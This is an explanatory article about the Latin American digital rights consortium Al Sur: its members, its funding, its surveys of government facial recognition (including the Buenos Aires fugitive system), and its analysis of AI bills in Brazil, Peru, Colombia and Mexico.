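# Al Sur: the Latin American digital rights consortium and its work on AI and surveillance

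## Who belongs to Al Sur and how it works

Al Sur (Spanish for "to the south") is a consortium of eleven civil society and academic organizations in eight Latin American countries. Its members work on human rights in digital technology, especially privacy and freedom of expression. They pool their research and advocacy on problems that several countries share, such as police use of facial recognition, new laws on artificial intelligence and government spyware. Each member is independent, with its own staff, donors and campaigns. Their joint work is mostly reports that compare several countries, and statements to governments and United Nations bodies.

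Al Sur existed by mid-2020, and possibly well before, but its founding date is unclear. In August 2020 one member, the Argentine civil rights association ADC, published *AlSur consortium*, a short notice about a group of eleven organizations that was already at work and had just opened a website. CELE, a research centre in Buenos Aires, describes itself as a founding member in *Informe de actividades*, the report on its work in 2025. Neither document gives a founding date.

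According to ADC, Al Sur's members wanted to share experience and technical skills, assess policies and international decisions that affect countries across the region, and present a regional position in forums where each had until then spoken for its own country. Álvarez Ugarte (2022), CELE's deputy director, hypothesizes in *The Digital Rights Movement in Latin America* that the movement arose mainly because threats of regulation alarmed people committed to a free internet. This is an insider's account of the movement as a whole, and it fits a centre for freedom of expression better than it fits Al Sur's work on surveillance, where the members ask for more legal limits on the state.

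### The members

| Member | Country | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| ADC (Asociación por los Derechos Civiles) | Argentina | Civil rights association in Buenos Aires |
| CELE (Centro de Estudios en Libertad de Expresión) | Argentina | University research centre on freedom of expression |
| Coding Rights | Brazil | Feminist organization working on technology and power |
| IDEC (Instituto Brasileiro de Defesa do Consumidor) | Brazil | Consumer association |
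| InternetLab | Brazil | Research centre on law and technology in São Paulo |
| Derechos Digitales | Chile | Nonprofit founded in 2005, with staff across the region |
| Fundación Karisma | Colombia | Digital rights foundation in Bogotá |
| R3D (Red en Defensa de los Derechos Digitales) | Mexico | Digital rights group known for its work on spyware |
| IPANDETEC | Panama | Institute for law and new technologies |
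| TEDIC | Paraguay | Digital rights group in Asunción |
| Hiperderecho | Peru | Digital rights group in Lima |

Ten of these organizations supplied data collectors for Al Sur's 2021 survey of facial recognition. CELE did not, and it completes the eleven.

The members do different kinds of work. IDEC defends consumers of every kind. CELE began in 2009 at the law school of the Universidad de Palermo, according to its *Anual Report 2024*, and it publishes in law journals and files court briefs. ADC has moved towards economic policy. The Ford Foundation's *How economic governance can safeguard civil rights* describes it as working inside trade and development negotiations at the OECD, the G20 and the South American trade bloc Mercosur.

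Al Sur had eleven members in 2020, in 2023 and in March 2024, when a speaker introduced the consortium at a United Nations consultation. It is unclear whether it has grown since. Al Sur held an induction session alongside its annual meeting in Buenos Aires in October 2025, and CELE describes the session in two ways. In one passage, CELE says it was for new members of the network, which would mean that organizations had joined. In the foreword, CELE's director, Agustina Del Campo, describes it as training for new members of Al Sur's organizations, which would mean new staff. Neither passage names a new organization.

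### How the members work together

Al Sur has little central organization of its own. Its fiscal sponsor is Derechos Digitales, according to *Al Sur Coalition*, a grant record from the Mott Foundation, an American philanthropy. A fiscal sponsor is an established organization that receives and accounts for money on behalf of a group, usually because the group is not a legal entity. Al Sur has, or had, at least some central staff, since the credits of the 2021 survey list one person, Cristian León, as affiliated with Al Sur itself. The 2025 annual meeting took place just before a CELE workshop in Buenos Aires that drew more than 150 people from five continents, which was convenient for organizations that would have sent people there anyway.

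In the survey credits of *Reconocimiento facial en América Latina*, Venturini and Garay explain that seven members proposed the method: Coding Rights, IPANDETEC, InternetLab, R3D, Derechos Digitales, TEDIC and Karisma. Thirteen people from ten members then collected the data in April and May 2021. They covered nine countries, but the members are based in only eight, so at least one team must have worked on a country other than its own.

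Every team filled in the same form for each government project it found. The form covered the project's purpose, status, start date and suppliers, including each supplier's home country and whether it had won a tender, received a direct contract or donated the equipment. Teams also recorded whether the project had a legal basis, whether the public had a say beforehand, whether anyone had studied the likely effect on privacy or human rights, whether the authorities planned an outside audit, and whether there were records of security failures or abuse. To answer these questions, they filed freedom of information requests, interviewed officials and companies, searched the press and government websites, and consulted journalists and activists. Each form named the organization that completed it, so an error can be traced to a team.

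A common form makes countries comparable, but only as far as officials in each country were willing to answer. It also lets a small writing team produce a regional report without doing the fieldwork in every country. Both writers, Jamila Venturini and Vladimir Garay, worked for Derechos Digitales. So did one of the three reviewers, María Paz Canales; the others were León and Juan Diego Castañeda of Karisma, who had also collected data. Derechos Digitales also supervised the firm that built the accompanying website. Nearly the whole consortium therefore supplied country evidence, but Derechos Digitales did most of the interpretation. The credits list no reviewer from outside the consortium.

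During the pandemic, Al Sur also led a joint study of 16 mobile apps that governments had included in their health strategies. GISWatch's *Latin America* cites the study for the problems it identified in the apps. Another joint study, on surveillance in seven countries, followed in 2025.

Joint advocacy takes less organization. The members agree on a text and one of them presents it. Derechos Digitales, a member, has Al Sur's 2023 submission on the Global Digital Compact, a United Nations agreement on digital cooperation, on its website (Derechos Digitales, *Al Sur’s Submission to the Global Digital Compact*, 2023). In March 2024, Paloma Lara-Castro, now public policy director at Derechos Digitales, delivered the consortium's statement (AlSur, *GDC Stakeholders Consultations*, 2024).

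Members sometimes approach governments directly. A session proposal at the Internet Governance Forum (2023), the United Nations' yearly meeting on internet policy, describes an effort to interest Latin American governments in a common agenda on digital security. The effort responded to new cybercrime treaties, which the organizers expected to force most countries to rewrite their laws and feared would widen police access to personal data. They listed one government speaker and five from civil society, including León and TEDIC's Maricarmen Sequera, and promised participants two analysis papers by Al Sur.

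### Consortium work and members' own work

Al Sur's members publish constantly on the same subjects in their own names, so their work is easily mistaken for the consortium's. Derechos Digitales' work is the hardest to tell apart from Al Sur's, because the organization works across the whole region, hosts Al Sur documents on its website, and has people who often write or speak for the consortium. Yet *Anual Report 2025* (Wahnish, 2026) shows that Al Sur is one of more than twenty networks to which Derechos Digitales belongs. The report files the 2025 surveillance study under research with partner networks and attributes it to the consortium. It lists separately, as Derechos Digitales' own research, a comparison of AI "sandboxes" (supervised trials of new systems under relaxed rules) in Latin America and Europe, and a brief to Ecuador's Constitutional Court against a new intelligence law.

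Members also work together on projects that are not Al Sur's. In July 2025, CELE and Karisma gave Colombia's Constitutional Court a joint opinion with two groups from outside the consortium. That August, CELE and Derechos Digitales signed a civil society paper for the Summit of the Americas with the free-expression organization Article 19 and others. Some members also belong to standing alliances. Derechos Digitales, Karisma and R3D are in a 14-member alliance to defend encryption with the American digital rights group EFF. Data Privacy Brasil's *Amplifying Global South Voices in Digital Rights Policymaking* records that InternetLab and TEDIC joined a Global South Alliance to which Derechos Digitales also belongs.

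Staff also move between these organizations. Garay, who co-wrote the 2021 survey at Derechos Digitales, was a senior coordinator at CELE by 2025. When several of the organizations take the same view of a bill, they may not have reached it independently.

The name on a document shows whose position it states. A journal article by CELE represents only CELE's position, and the other ten members may disagree with it.

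### Who pays

The National Endowment for Democracy, a Washington foundation financed by the US Congress, funded the 2021 survey, according to Al Sur's website for the survey. This could matter because the survey aimed partly to identify the suppliers' home countries, and some suppliers were Chinese. But the website names the United States and France as well as China as home to influential suppliers.

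The consortium's clearest source of general support was a $200,000 grant from the Mott Foundation for July 2023 to June 2025. It funded documenting threats and abuses, joint reports to authorities, training and advocacy. Divided evenly, the grant would give each member about $9,000 a year. That can pay for meetings and some coordination, but hardly for researchers in eight countries, so the members must be covering much of the cost of joint work themselves.

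Mott's next grant was another $200,000, for 2026 and 2027, to Derechos Digitales for its own work on surveillance, according to Mott Foundation's *General Purposes*. The foundation mentions the organization's leadership within Al Sur as a reason for confidence in it, but its description of the grant doesn't earmark any money for the consortium.

Derechos Digitales is a much larger organization. Its 2025 revenue was 1,027 million Chilean pesos, or roughly $1.1 million, according to Wahnish's figures. It passes some of its income on to others. Ford Foundation's *Core support for the Rapid Response Fund for Digital Rights* records $350,000 for 2025 and 2026 towards a fund from which Derechos Digitales makes emergency grants. In 2025 the fund received 77 applications and supported 16 of them with a total of just over $90,000. This money is not part of Al Sur's budget, but it helps explain why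 Derechos Digitales handles so much of the consortium's administration.

Funding for the field became scarcer in 2025. Del Campo writes in CELE's report that cuts in international cooperation unsettled both civil society and philanthropy. CELE still gained new donors and two more researchers that year.

### Terms used in Al Sur's work

Biometric data are measurements of the body that can identify a person, such as a fingerprint, an iris or the proportions of a face. People can't replace their face after a leak the way they can replace a password. Venturini and Garay point out that facial recognition is less precise than fingerprint or iris scanning. But it needs no contact, so a city can run it on a whole street without the people walking there knowing.

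A facial recognition system combines a camera, software to analyse the image, and a database of known faces. The software typically turns each face into a list of numbers, compares it with the stored ones, and signals a match if the similarity passes a set threshold. Checking that a pensioner is who she claims to be takes one comparison, between her face and her stored photograph. Searching a crowd for fugitives means comparing every passer-by with everyone on a watchlist, so even a small error rate can produce many false alarms. If the software wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, a station with 100,000 passengers a day will have about a hundred false alarms daily, however few fugitives take the train. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more fugitives.

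Facial recognition can fail because the picture is too dark, the database is out of date, or the developers trained the software on too narrow a range of faces. Venturini and Garay write that the problem is much worse for women, dark-skinned people and trans people.

Data protection law governs how governments and companies may collect, use and share information about people. It generally requires them to have a lawful reason and a stated purpose, and many such laws classify biometric data as sensitive and apply stricter rules to it. Latin American lawyers often base data protection on a right to "informational self-determination", meaning a person's control over information about themselves.

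An authority carries out an impact assessment before it uses a system, to study the harm the system might cause. Venturini and Garay distinguish privacy assessments, which cover the risks of using personal data, from human rights assessments, which cover every right a policy might damage and how to address that damage. A system that protects personal data perfectly could pass a privacy assessment but fail a human rights assessment if, for instance, it led to wrongful arrests. An audit examines how a system performs once it is running.

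The Inter-American human rights system has a commission in Washington and a court in San José, Costa Rica, which apply the American Convention on Human Rights and related treaties. People who have found no remedy at home can complain to the commission, which can refer a case to the court if the state accepts the court's jurisdiction. The court's judgments bind that state. In a 2026 guide to the convention and state surveillance, EFF says the system requires governments that monitor people to have a clear and precise law, a legitimate aim, and measures that are necessary and proportionate to that aim, under independent civilian oversight. CELE measures bills on online speech against a similar three-part test. Members also address the commission and the court in their own names. Derechos Digitales took part in the commission's regional hearing on AI and human rights in March 2025, and that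 November CELE sent the court its observations on Guatemala's request for an advisory opinion on democracy.

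## Two surveys of government facial recognition, 2021 and 2025

Al Sur has published two regional surveys of governments' use of facial recognition. Venturini and Garay's 2021 survey listed 38 initiatives in nine countries, where an initiative is one public-sector project, whether planned, on trial, running or ended. The 2025 survey brought the list to 83 in 15 countries. Both surveys are most useful as collections of cases, with details of who bought a system, from whom and under what rules. They are much weaker as counts, and the increase is poor evidence of how fast the technology spread.

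### What the 2021 survey found

The members' common form limited the survey to systems that are part of a public policy. Venturini and Garay left out shops, shopping centres, private banks and online commerce. They also left out face-unlocking on phones and apps, unless people needed it to access a public service. They acknowledge that private systems can also do serious harm, and they describe the survey as a first step rather than a full list.

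Chile had ten of the 38 initiatives, Brazil six, Colombia five, Argentina four and Peru one. Mexico, Panama and Paraguay had three each, as did Costa Rica, the one country in the survey where Al Sur has no member. Twenty-two initiatives were active, eight were being installed, three were on trial and five had ended. Only seven of the 38 began before 2018.

Authorities ended few of the five systems out of concern for rights. Brazilian courts stopped two, both in the São Paulo metro. In one case, the consumer association IDEC, an Al Sur member acting in its own name, sued over cameras that read passengers' faces and emotions, and won an order for 100,000 reais in collective damages. Two more, in Colombia and Chile, never went into operation. Chilean authorities withdrew the fifth, a mobile app for obtaining a government password, after breakdowns and security failures.

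Thirty initiatives served public security and 31 monitored public spaces, and many did both. But ten controlled access to economic and social rights such as state benefits. Brazil's pension system, for example, was replacing its yearly in-person "proof of life" with a selfie that software compares with a stored photograph. If the check fails, a pensioner could lose her income. A total that counts such systems together with street cameras is hard to interpret.

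The legal findings are more solid. Teams found a claimed legal basis in only 14 of the 38 cases, and most of the rules that officials cited did not mention facial recognition or biometric data. Some authorities relied on rules for ordinary video cameras, and others cited a general duty, such as preventing fare evasion, that facial recognition might help them perform. The local experts consulted for the survey thought none of the rules were adequate from a human rights standpoint.

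Almost no prior consultation took place. In Chile, elected regional councillors discussed one surveillance system. In Buenos Aires, organizations could send letters about a bill on the city's system, but the legislature's human rights committee never held the debate it had planned.

Venturini and Garay are inconsistent about impact assessments, counting one in one passage and two in another. The one they describe is hardly an assessment. In reply to ADC, the city of Buenos Aires said it had run tests to reduce the error rate and had restricted staff access. Of the three "audits," one was a mayor's announcement that audits might follow, another was a university's supervision of equipment installation in Bogotá, and the third was a committee of Buenos Aires legislators. None was an independent measurement of how often a working system misidentified people. The survey also gives its total as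 40 in this passage, but this error doesn't change the finding.

### Suppliers and contracts

The survey set out above all to identify the companies behind the systems. Five of its cases show how much the arrangements varied.

| Place | Main contractor | Contract value | How the government obtained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coahuila, Mexico | Dahua (China) | about $29.5 million | Direct award |
| Aguascalientes, Mexico | SYM Servicios Integrales (Mexico) | about $36.1 million | Direct award |
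| Panama | Huawei (China) | $9.3 million | Gift from the Chinese government |
| Bogotá, Colombia | EMTEL (Colombia) | about $3.1 million | Agreement between public bodies |
| Buenos Aires, Argentina | Danaide (Argentina) | about $1.5 million | Direct award |

These sums cover more than facial recognition. In Aguascalientes the contract paid for a whole police command centre, and only 40 of its cameras could recognize faces. Dividing the full amount by those 40 cameras would give about $900,000 each. Coahuila's contract, which covered 300 such cameras in 11 cities, is a better indication of price, though it also included maintenance.

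The United States sanctioned Dahua, the company involved in Coahuila, in 2019 over its part in the persecution of a Muslim minority in China. Dahua told the Mexican press that it had adapted its algorithms to the "Mexican phenotype", which led Venturini and Garay to suspect that it had trained them on images of Mexicans. They inferred this from a sales claim, and the survey contains no direct evidence for it.

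In Panama, China covered the cost with a loan that Panama did not have to repay. Such a gift lets a government avoid the budget debate where legislators might ask what the system is for. In Lima, the company Desarrollos Terrestres gave districts cameras and a monitoring system in return for help installing its telecommunications networks.

Bogotá's system failed because there was no database of photographs to compare faces with. Officials had received warnings about this before they signed.

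Local companies often hold the contract while the software comes from abroad. Danaide, for example, ran the Buenos Aires system on software that the survey attributes to the Russian company NtechLab. Access Now (2021), an international digital rights organization, likewise found that Latin American governments bought most of their surveillance technology from Asia, Europe and the United States, directly or through resellers. ADC worked on both studies, so their findings are not fully independent. The biggest gap in Al Sur's data is in Chile, which had the most initiatives. Public bodies there answered information requests so slowly that the team could name suppliers for only one municipality.

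### The 2025 survey

Xavier Ibarreche coordinated the second survey, *Reconocimiento facial y tecnologías de vigilancia en América Latina* (2025), and wrote it with Carolina Martínez Elebi and Camila Di Lorenzo. Brodersen (2025) interviewed all three about it for the Argentine newspaper Clarín, in *Reconocimiento facial*. Brodersen dates the survey to November 2025, but the file is in a folder dated August on Al Sur's website, and Derechos Digitales was already citing it on 7 November, in Camacho Gutiérrez (2025), *Uso de sistemas de reconocimiento facial y ciberpatrullaje en contextos de protesta*. Al Sur probably uploaded the file in August and publicized it in November.

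Ibarreche calls the method journalistic. Between late 2024 and early 2025, the team checked which of the 38 initiatives from the 2021 survey were still running and which had changed. It then searched the press, official documents and company data for new ones, and added 45. For each country, it filled in a structured form on suppliers, the origin of the technology, the type of contract and the project's status. The team also used data analysis software to trace links between companies, and interviewed specialists in commercial practice about how such products circulate.

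This shifted the emphasis from rights safeguards to trade. According to Ibarreche, Brazil is the region's main destination for Chinese surveillance technology. Argentina's suppliers come from Cuba, Japan, France and Canada, alongside a local company that has been winning one municipality after another. Di Lorenzo argues that the United States, China and the European Union are writing rules for this trade while Latin American governments treat it as minor and concentrate on exporting crops and minerals. This is a plausible description of trade policy, but it fits poorly with the authors' main complaint, because export rules written in Washington or Brussels would not limit whom a mayor in Mendoza could use the cameras to search for.

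Ibarreche says official information was fairly accessible in Argentina, but the team could confirm some details of contracts and operation only through investigative journalism. The survey therefore probably over-represents projects that journalists have already covered.

### Why the totals do not measure growth

The total rose from 38 initiatives in 2021 to 83 in 2025, but the second survey covered six more countries and counted all 38 earlier initiatives again, including five that had already ended in 2021. The totals therefore don't show that government use of facial recognition doubled in four years. The average per country rose by about 30%, from 4.2 to 5.5, though this also counts projects that had ended. Some of the 45 initiatives added in 2025 may have been running in 2021 without Al Sur knowing.

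Argentina is a better comparison because Ibarreche gives the number of active systems for both years, four in 2021 and six in 2025. The federal biometric database SIBIOS and the systems in Tigre and Salta were still running in 2025. The Buenos Aires system was no longer active after a court order, and Brodersen names new projects in Santa Fe, Mendoza and Quilmes. If those three are the rest of the six, Argentina gained three systems and lost one. That looks like real growth, although part of the increase could come from a more thorough search.

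Al Sur's surveys miss many projects in Brazil. *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (O Jacaré, 2025) reports on a study by CESeC, a Brazilian research centre on public security, and the federal public defender's office, which found at least 376 active facial recognition projects in the country in April 2025. Together they could watch nearly 83 million people, about 40% of the population. Al Sur listed six Brazilian initiatives in 2021, two of which concerned driving licences and pensions rather than policing. The number of projects grew in the four years between the two counts, and the researchers may have divided projects differently. But Al Sur's 2025 list, which covers 15 countries and includes ended projects, still has less than a quarter as many projects as CESeC counted in Brazil alone.

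This undermines any ranking of countries. Ibarreche told Clarín that Chile has the most active initiatives in the region, followed by Brazil. He rightly added that the survey does not name a "most watched" country, because Chile's lead most likely reflects where Al Sur's researchers looked hardest.

This weakens the totals more than the findings on law and oversight. The 38 cases were not a random sample, so "14 of 38" is not an estimate for the whole region. But if governments had routinely assessed and audited these systems, ten organizations looking for such documents would have found more than a handful. The Brazilian study also reports that regulation lags behind use, and that Brazil lacks both a law on these cameras and external controls.

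### The Buenos Aires fugitive system

The best-documented case in either survey is the Fugitive Facial Recognition System of the city of Buenos Aires. Mayor Horacio Rodríguez Larreta launched it in 2019 and promised that the city would use it only to find people wanted by the courts. According to Abel (2026), in *Controles al reconocimiento facial*, an article on the Argentine news site AgendAR, the system ran automatically and nobody monitored it. It took each person's identity number from the national list of fugitives and used it to fetch a photograph from the national civil registry. It then loaded the photographs into a search engine connected to the city's cameras and raised an alert when a passer-by resembled one of them.

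In 2019 the police detained Guillermo Ibarrola, who had the same name as a wanted man. He tried to explain the mistake, but according to Derechos Digitales, the authorities corrected it only after six days, while moving him to a provincial prison.

The software may have read Ibarrola's face correctly. If the fugitive list attached his identity number to the other man's warrant, the system would have retrieved Ibarrola's own photograph and matched him to it. Abel writes that errors in the list, which a person could easily have spotted but an algorithm could not, led to the arrest of innocent people. Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026) also attributes several wrongful detentions to the list's poor quality. More accurate face matching would not prevent such errors, but a clerk who checked the warrant before the police acted might have caught them.

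Two legal challenges followed. ADC brought a constitutional action in its own name, and in 2020 the digital rights observatory ODIA began a separate case, in which the human rights organization CELS took part. Neither ODIA nor CELS is a member of Al Sur. ODIA's case led a city court to suspend the system in September 2022, after evidence in the proceedings showed how far its use exceeded its purpose. Amnesty International reports that the city had retrieved biometric data from the civil registry about ten million times, although the fugitive list never held more than about 40,000 people (a footnote puts it at 46,000 before a clean-up in 2020). Repeated requests for the same person could explain part of that gap. Technical analysis also showed that the city had loaded 15,459 people into the search engine who were not on the fugitive list and whom no court had authorized it to search for.

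The city had rules against this. A 2019 ministerial resolution strictly limited the system's use and required officials to destroy data once a court order lapsed, and a 2020 law provided for an oversight committee. People found out what was happening only through a lawsuit.

The system was still suspended when Amnesty wrote its report, published in August 2026. In October, Abel reported that the courts had lifted the suspension on condition that someone can audit the system, and had barred the supplier from training its own AI on the city's camera footage. He gives no date for the ruling, and no other outlet appears to have confirmed it. He reported that the parties were still discussing what kind of audit to carry out, so the system is probably not running again yet.

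The simplest audit is a closed-box test, in which testers feed images into the software and check whether errors fall more heavily on some groups than on others. A deeper audit examines the data and their effect on privacy, and the most thorough takes the system apart and tests each component. A closed-box test could measure false matches, but it would not reveal who had loaded 15,459 extra people. Access to information is also an obstacle, since about a year before Abel's article the supplier said that it could not provide any because it only held a licence to another company's product. The city now wants a more transparent supplier, reportedly the American company Clearview AI. It also wants judges to request each search instead of the system copying the whole fugitive list, a change that would directly address what went wrong in 2019.

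### A ban or use with safeguards

The 2025 survey calls on governments to prohibit facial recognition for surveillance in public spaces. Martínez Elebi rejects the idea of balancing privacy against security in this case. To find one fugitive in a station, the cameras must scan everyone who walks through it, and she argues that a search of the whole population cannot be necessary or proportionate under Inter-American standards. She says the police have less intrusive means, such as targeted investigation, court-ordered measures, and ordinary cameras that do not identify people. She adds that the systems' errors fall hardest on groups that already suffer discrimination.

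The first of these arguments is stronger because it would hold even if the software never made a mistake. The argument from error depends on evidence that is still patchy. Venturini and Garay cite a Brazilian finding that 90% of 151 people arrested through facial recognition were Black. The disparity is striking, but it combines the software's errors with the make-up of the wanted lists and the placement of the cameras, and it's impossible to tell from this figure alone how much each contributed.

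Governments defend the systems as a way to catch criminals. *Regulating facial recognition in Latin America* (Caeiro 2022), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, quotes the deputy mayor of Buenos Aires as saying in 2019 that the police could now work more efficiently. Argentina's transport minister said that 82% of passengers already felt safe on trains and would now feel safer still. These were predictions made at a launch, whereas Brazilian authorities have reported actual arrests from matches at large public events. Amnesty International notes that they present these arrests as successes. Some of the people arrested may well have been dangerous, and a ban would rule out such arrests. But the number of arrests does not show how many innocent people the police stopped, or how many of the fugitives they would have caught anyway. Neither the authorities' statements nor Al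 Sur's surveys include those figures.

Others accept police use under certain conditions. Caeiro criticizes city governments for deploying the cameras without properly assessing the effect on human rights and for failing to protect the public adequately. Badillo (2023), in *Navigating the complexities of facial recognition for public security in Latin America*, asks governments to assess the consequences first and not to expect technology to solve every problem. On this view, the failures that Al Sur documents are reasons to regulate. A city could publish its error rates, have a judge approve each name on the watchlist, require an officer to check the warrant before an arrest, and let outsiders inspect the access records.

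The Buenos Aires case counts against this position, because the city had written limits and exceeded them. It does not disprove the position, because the city never put the more demanding safeguards into practice. Access records did expose the abuse, but only once a court examined them in 2022, three years after the launch. A ban is easier to enforce, because any working system violates it and nobody has to audit software that the supplier won't open to inspection.

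The use of facial recognition at protests strengthens the case for a ban. Camacho Gutiérrez describes Argentine press reports that the security ministry used Russian software called LUNA to identify at least 29 people after a pensioners' demonstration in March 2025, and sought their detention. In Peru, the police announced that they would use facial recognition at the youth protests of September 2025, and promised to identify and punish anyone who caused violence. Amnesty interviewed 21 people in Buenos Aires, many of them journalists, activists or pensioners, and found that some were protesting less because they feared the state would identify them. The group was small and chosen largely for its involvement in protest, so the interviews can't show how common this fear is. They do provide concrete examples of a harm that accurate software would increase.

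A ban on street cameras that recognize faces as people pass might not cover all of this. In an earlier case, from 2022, investigators used LUNA after a protest had ended to compare registry photographs with footage from security cameras and the press. Martínez Elebi's wording, a ban on facial recognition "for surveillance in public spaces", could be read to include or exclude such searches. Legislators who adopted it would have to decide whether the police may still run a recorded face through a database, and whether they need a judge's permission.

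## Al Sur on AI bills and data protection law

Latin American legislators are considering hundreds of AI proposals. Al Sur's *Caminos regulatorios para la IA en América Latina* (Regulatory Paths for AI in Latin America) collects case studies on how Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Peru were handling AI regulation. It probably dates from 2024, since it counts bills from 2023 and its criticism of Peru fits the period before Peru's detailed AI rules of September 2025.

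*A comprehensive analysis by AlSur examines Latin America's AI regulation efforts*, by the media policy observatory Observacom, summarizes the study. Al Sur mainly criticizes legislators for reacting to events one at a time, without a general legal framework or enough knowledge of conditions in their own country. It says governments have treated AI mainly as a means of economic and social development. It wants them to consider harms such as mass surveillance, false information that distorts elections, and biased automated decisions about health care, schooling and jobs. It also points out that governments cannot check whether a system meets Inter-American human rights standards if nobody can explain how the system reaches its decisions.

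Much of this still fits Brazil and Colombia in late 2026. Peru has since adopted risk rules, though they may be hard to enforce.

### Brazil

Al Sur found that Brazilian legislators were filing bills on single uses of AI in response to the latest scandal, while a general AI law was pending. After students used AI to make fake nude images of fellow students, legislators filed at least 25 bills on the subject in 2023. Al Sur also says that foreign legislation has led Brazil to adapt its rules to "techno-solutionist projects", which treat technology as the answer to social problems.

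Introducing twenty-five bills on one subject is certainly wasteful, but legislators were not necessarily wrong to act. The harm was specific and had identifiable victims, and a general AI law aimed at developers and companies might do little about a student who makes such an image at home.

The general law is Bill 2338 of 2023, which the Senate passed in December 2024. Lins (2026) reports in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that in June 2026 the president of the Chamber of Deputies, Hugo Motta, postponed the Chamber's vote until it reached an understanding with the Senate. The deputy responsible for the text, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) reports that Ribeiro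 was still responsible for the text in late August 2026, during an election campaign.

Two narrower bills advanced in the Chamber's science and technology committee. In June it approved a bill on the rights of consumers who deal with AI, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). The bill would require transparency and audits against discrimination, and would let people demand human review of automated decisions and deletion of their data. The committee also approved Bill 6706 of 2025, which would apply data protection rules to the data that AI systems use, according to Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial*. Neither bill is law yet. Both support Al Sur's point about piecemeal lawmaking, although they cover broad rights and don't look like reactions to a scandal.

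### Peru

Peru passed Law 31814 in July 2023, the first law in Latin America specifically on promoting AI. Al Sur argued that the state had created institutions to encourage the ethical use of technology but had neglected to analyse the risks of AI and decide how to deal with them. The law's content supports this criticism. *Regulación sobre inteligencia artificial en América Latina y el Caribe* (Gutiérrez and Hurtado, 2026), a policy report from the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá, cites the Peruvian academic Gianfranco Mejía, who describes the law as short and declaratory, with no concrete obligations.

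The government filled part of this gap with a regulation published on 9 September 2025. It uses risk-based regulation, in which the rules grow stricter with the danger of a use, and has three levels:

- "Undue" risk, which is prohibited.
- High risk, which is allowed with restrictions.
- Acceptable risk, which is subject only to general principles and rules.

Public bodies must carry out an impact assessment before using a high-risk system. For companies the assessment is voluntary.

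The regulation took effect in January 2026, but many duties, including those on transparency, begin on different dates between September 2026 and September 2030. Enforcement looks weak. The lead authority, the government's digital transformation secretariat, cannot inspect or punish companies. That work is divided among sector regulators, the competition agency, the data protection authority, the cybercrime police and others.

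The regulation may also be vulnerable in court. A regulation is supposed to implement a law, and Law 31814 only promotes AI, so Mejía expects companies to argue that the duties imposed on them have no legal basis. He also warns that many of the prohibitions are conditional, and that their reach will depend on how officials apply them to particular cases. This matters for the surveillance that Al Sur studies, because Peru's police promised to use facial recognition at youth protests the same month the regulation appeared.

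Peru has nevertheless passed nine laws centred on AI, more than any other country in the region. One, from April 2025, makes the use of AI an aggravating factor in several crimes. Its Congress has nearly fifty more bills, which Mejía sees as a sign of haste. Al Sur's charge that nobody had analysed the risks is therefore out of date, though its broader complaint about scattered lawmaking still applies.

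### Colombia and Mexico

Colombia had ethics frameworks for AI, but Al Sur found them unconnected to existing law on data protection and copyright. A company that trains a system on customer records already has legal duties to those customers, and an ethics framework that omits those duties gives the company an incomplete picture of what it must do.

Colombia still has no general AI law. The latest attempt, Bill 025 of 2026, was before the House of Representatives in August. It would require risk and impact assessments, transparency, human oversight and monitoring for systems that could significantly affect fundamental rights, and it would penalize violations. The science ministry would be the national AI authority and could update the list of high-risk uses after public consultation.

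Arias Rivera (2026), in *Colombia is Preparing a Poor Copy of the EU's AI Act*, accepts the bill's purpose but thinks Colombia lacks the expertise and money to enforce it. He also worries about who would bear the burden. Small Colombian companies often build their products on foreign models without access to the training data or the developers' internal tests. The European law puts most of the documentation duties for high-risk systems on the provider, while the company using the system is mainly responsible for how it is used. If Colombia copies those duties without considering who controls the technology, local companies could face obligations they can't meet while the foreign developer escapes them. The objection is serious, but legislators could answer much of it by redrafting the duties and funding the regulator.

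The bill's political prospects are poor. The Historic Pact, the party whose legislators introduced it, left government in August. Congress has also shelved earlier AI bills. The Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Regulation in Latin America*, written no later than 2025, counted at least four shelved in Colombia and three under review. Congress did pass a narrow criminal law, Law 2502 of 2025, which increases the penalty for impersonating someone with AI. The Constitutional Court upheld it in July 2026.

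The Future of Privacy Forum counted two AI bills under review in Mexico and at least four that had been shelved. It is unclear whether any general bill has advanced since. Al Sur objected that Mexico's approach copied the European risk model and focused on risks that did not yet exist, while ignoring mass biometric surveillance in the name of national security.

The first half of this seems overstated. The European Union's AI Act covers many uses that already exist, such as software that screens job applicants, and it restricts live facial recognition by police in public places. A faithful copy would therefore address some of Al Sur's concerns. But the European act does not apply to systems used only for national security. If Mexico copied that exemption, its law would not cover the surveillance that Al Sur describes.

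### Who took part in the drafting

Al Sur's harshest finding is that the effective participation of civil society in building legal frameworks for AI "has been null" in Peru, Mexico and Colombia, and that this has produced lasting distrust about human rights guarantees. Al Sur does not include Brazil in this finding. Its main recommendation is that civil society, academics and technical specialists take part in public discussion of the rules, and that the state set clear limits on AI in dialogue with them.

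Organizations did get some chances to speak. Derechos Digitales' *Anual Report* (2026) says the organization made a submission at a public hearing in Colombia, asking for a broad gender perspective. It is unclear which bill the hearing concerned or whether legislators changed the text in response. The submission was a member's own work, and there is no clear record of evidence given on an AI bill in Al Sur's name. This one case doesn't refute Al Sur's claim, which depends on the word "effective", because an organization can testify at a hearing without influencing anything.

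Peru's regulation changed a lot during drafting. The first draft, in May 2024, covered only the public sector. The second, that November, covered everyone and placed requirements on companies that Mejía thought went beyond the law. The final version still covered companies but required less of them than of public bodies. The best test of Al Sur's claim would be to find out whose comments led to these changes. Al Sur is also an interested party, since its members are among the organizations that would gain a role in the process.

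Consultation doesn't guarantee a law either. Chile consulted widely on its 2021 national AI policy, although Gutiérrez and Hurtado note that the process was limited to "qualified" citizens. Five years later, the country still has no general AI law.

### Whether the diagnosis held

In October 2026 Derechos Digitales returned to three of the four countries, Brazil, Colombia and Peru, in its own report, *Hacia dónde va la regulación de la IA en la región*. It found a trend towards fragmented and reactive rules, while general bills stalled or were narrowed. It also found that legislators were neglecting disinformation, gender-based violence carried out through technology, and the energy and water that data centres consume.

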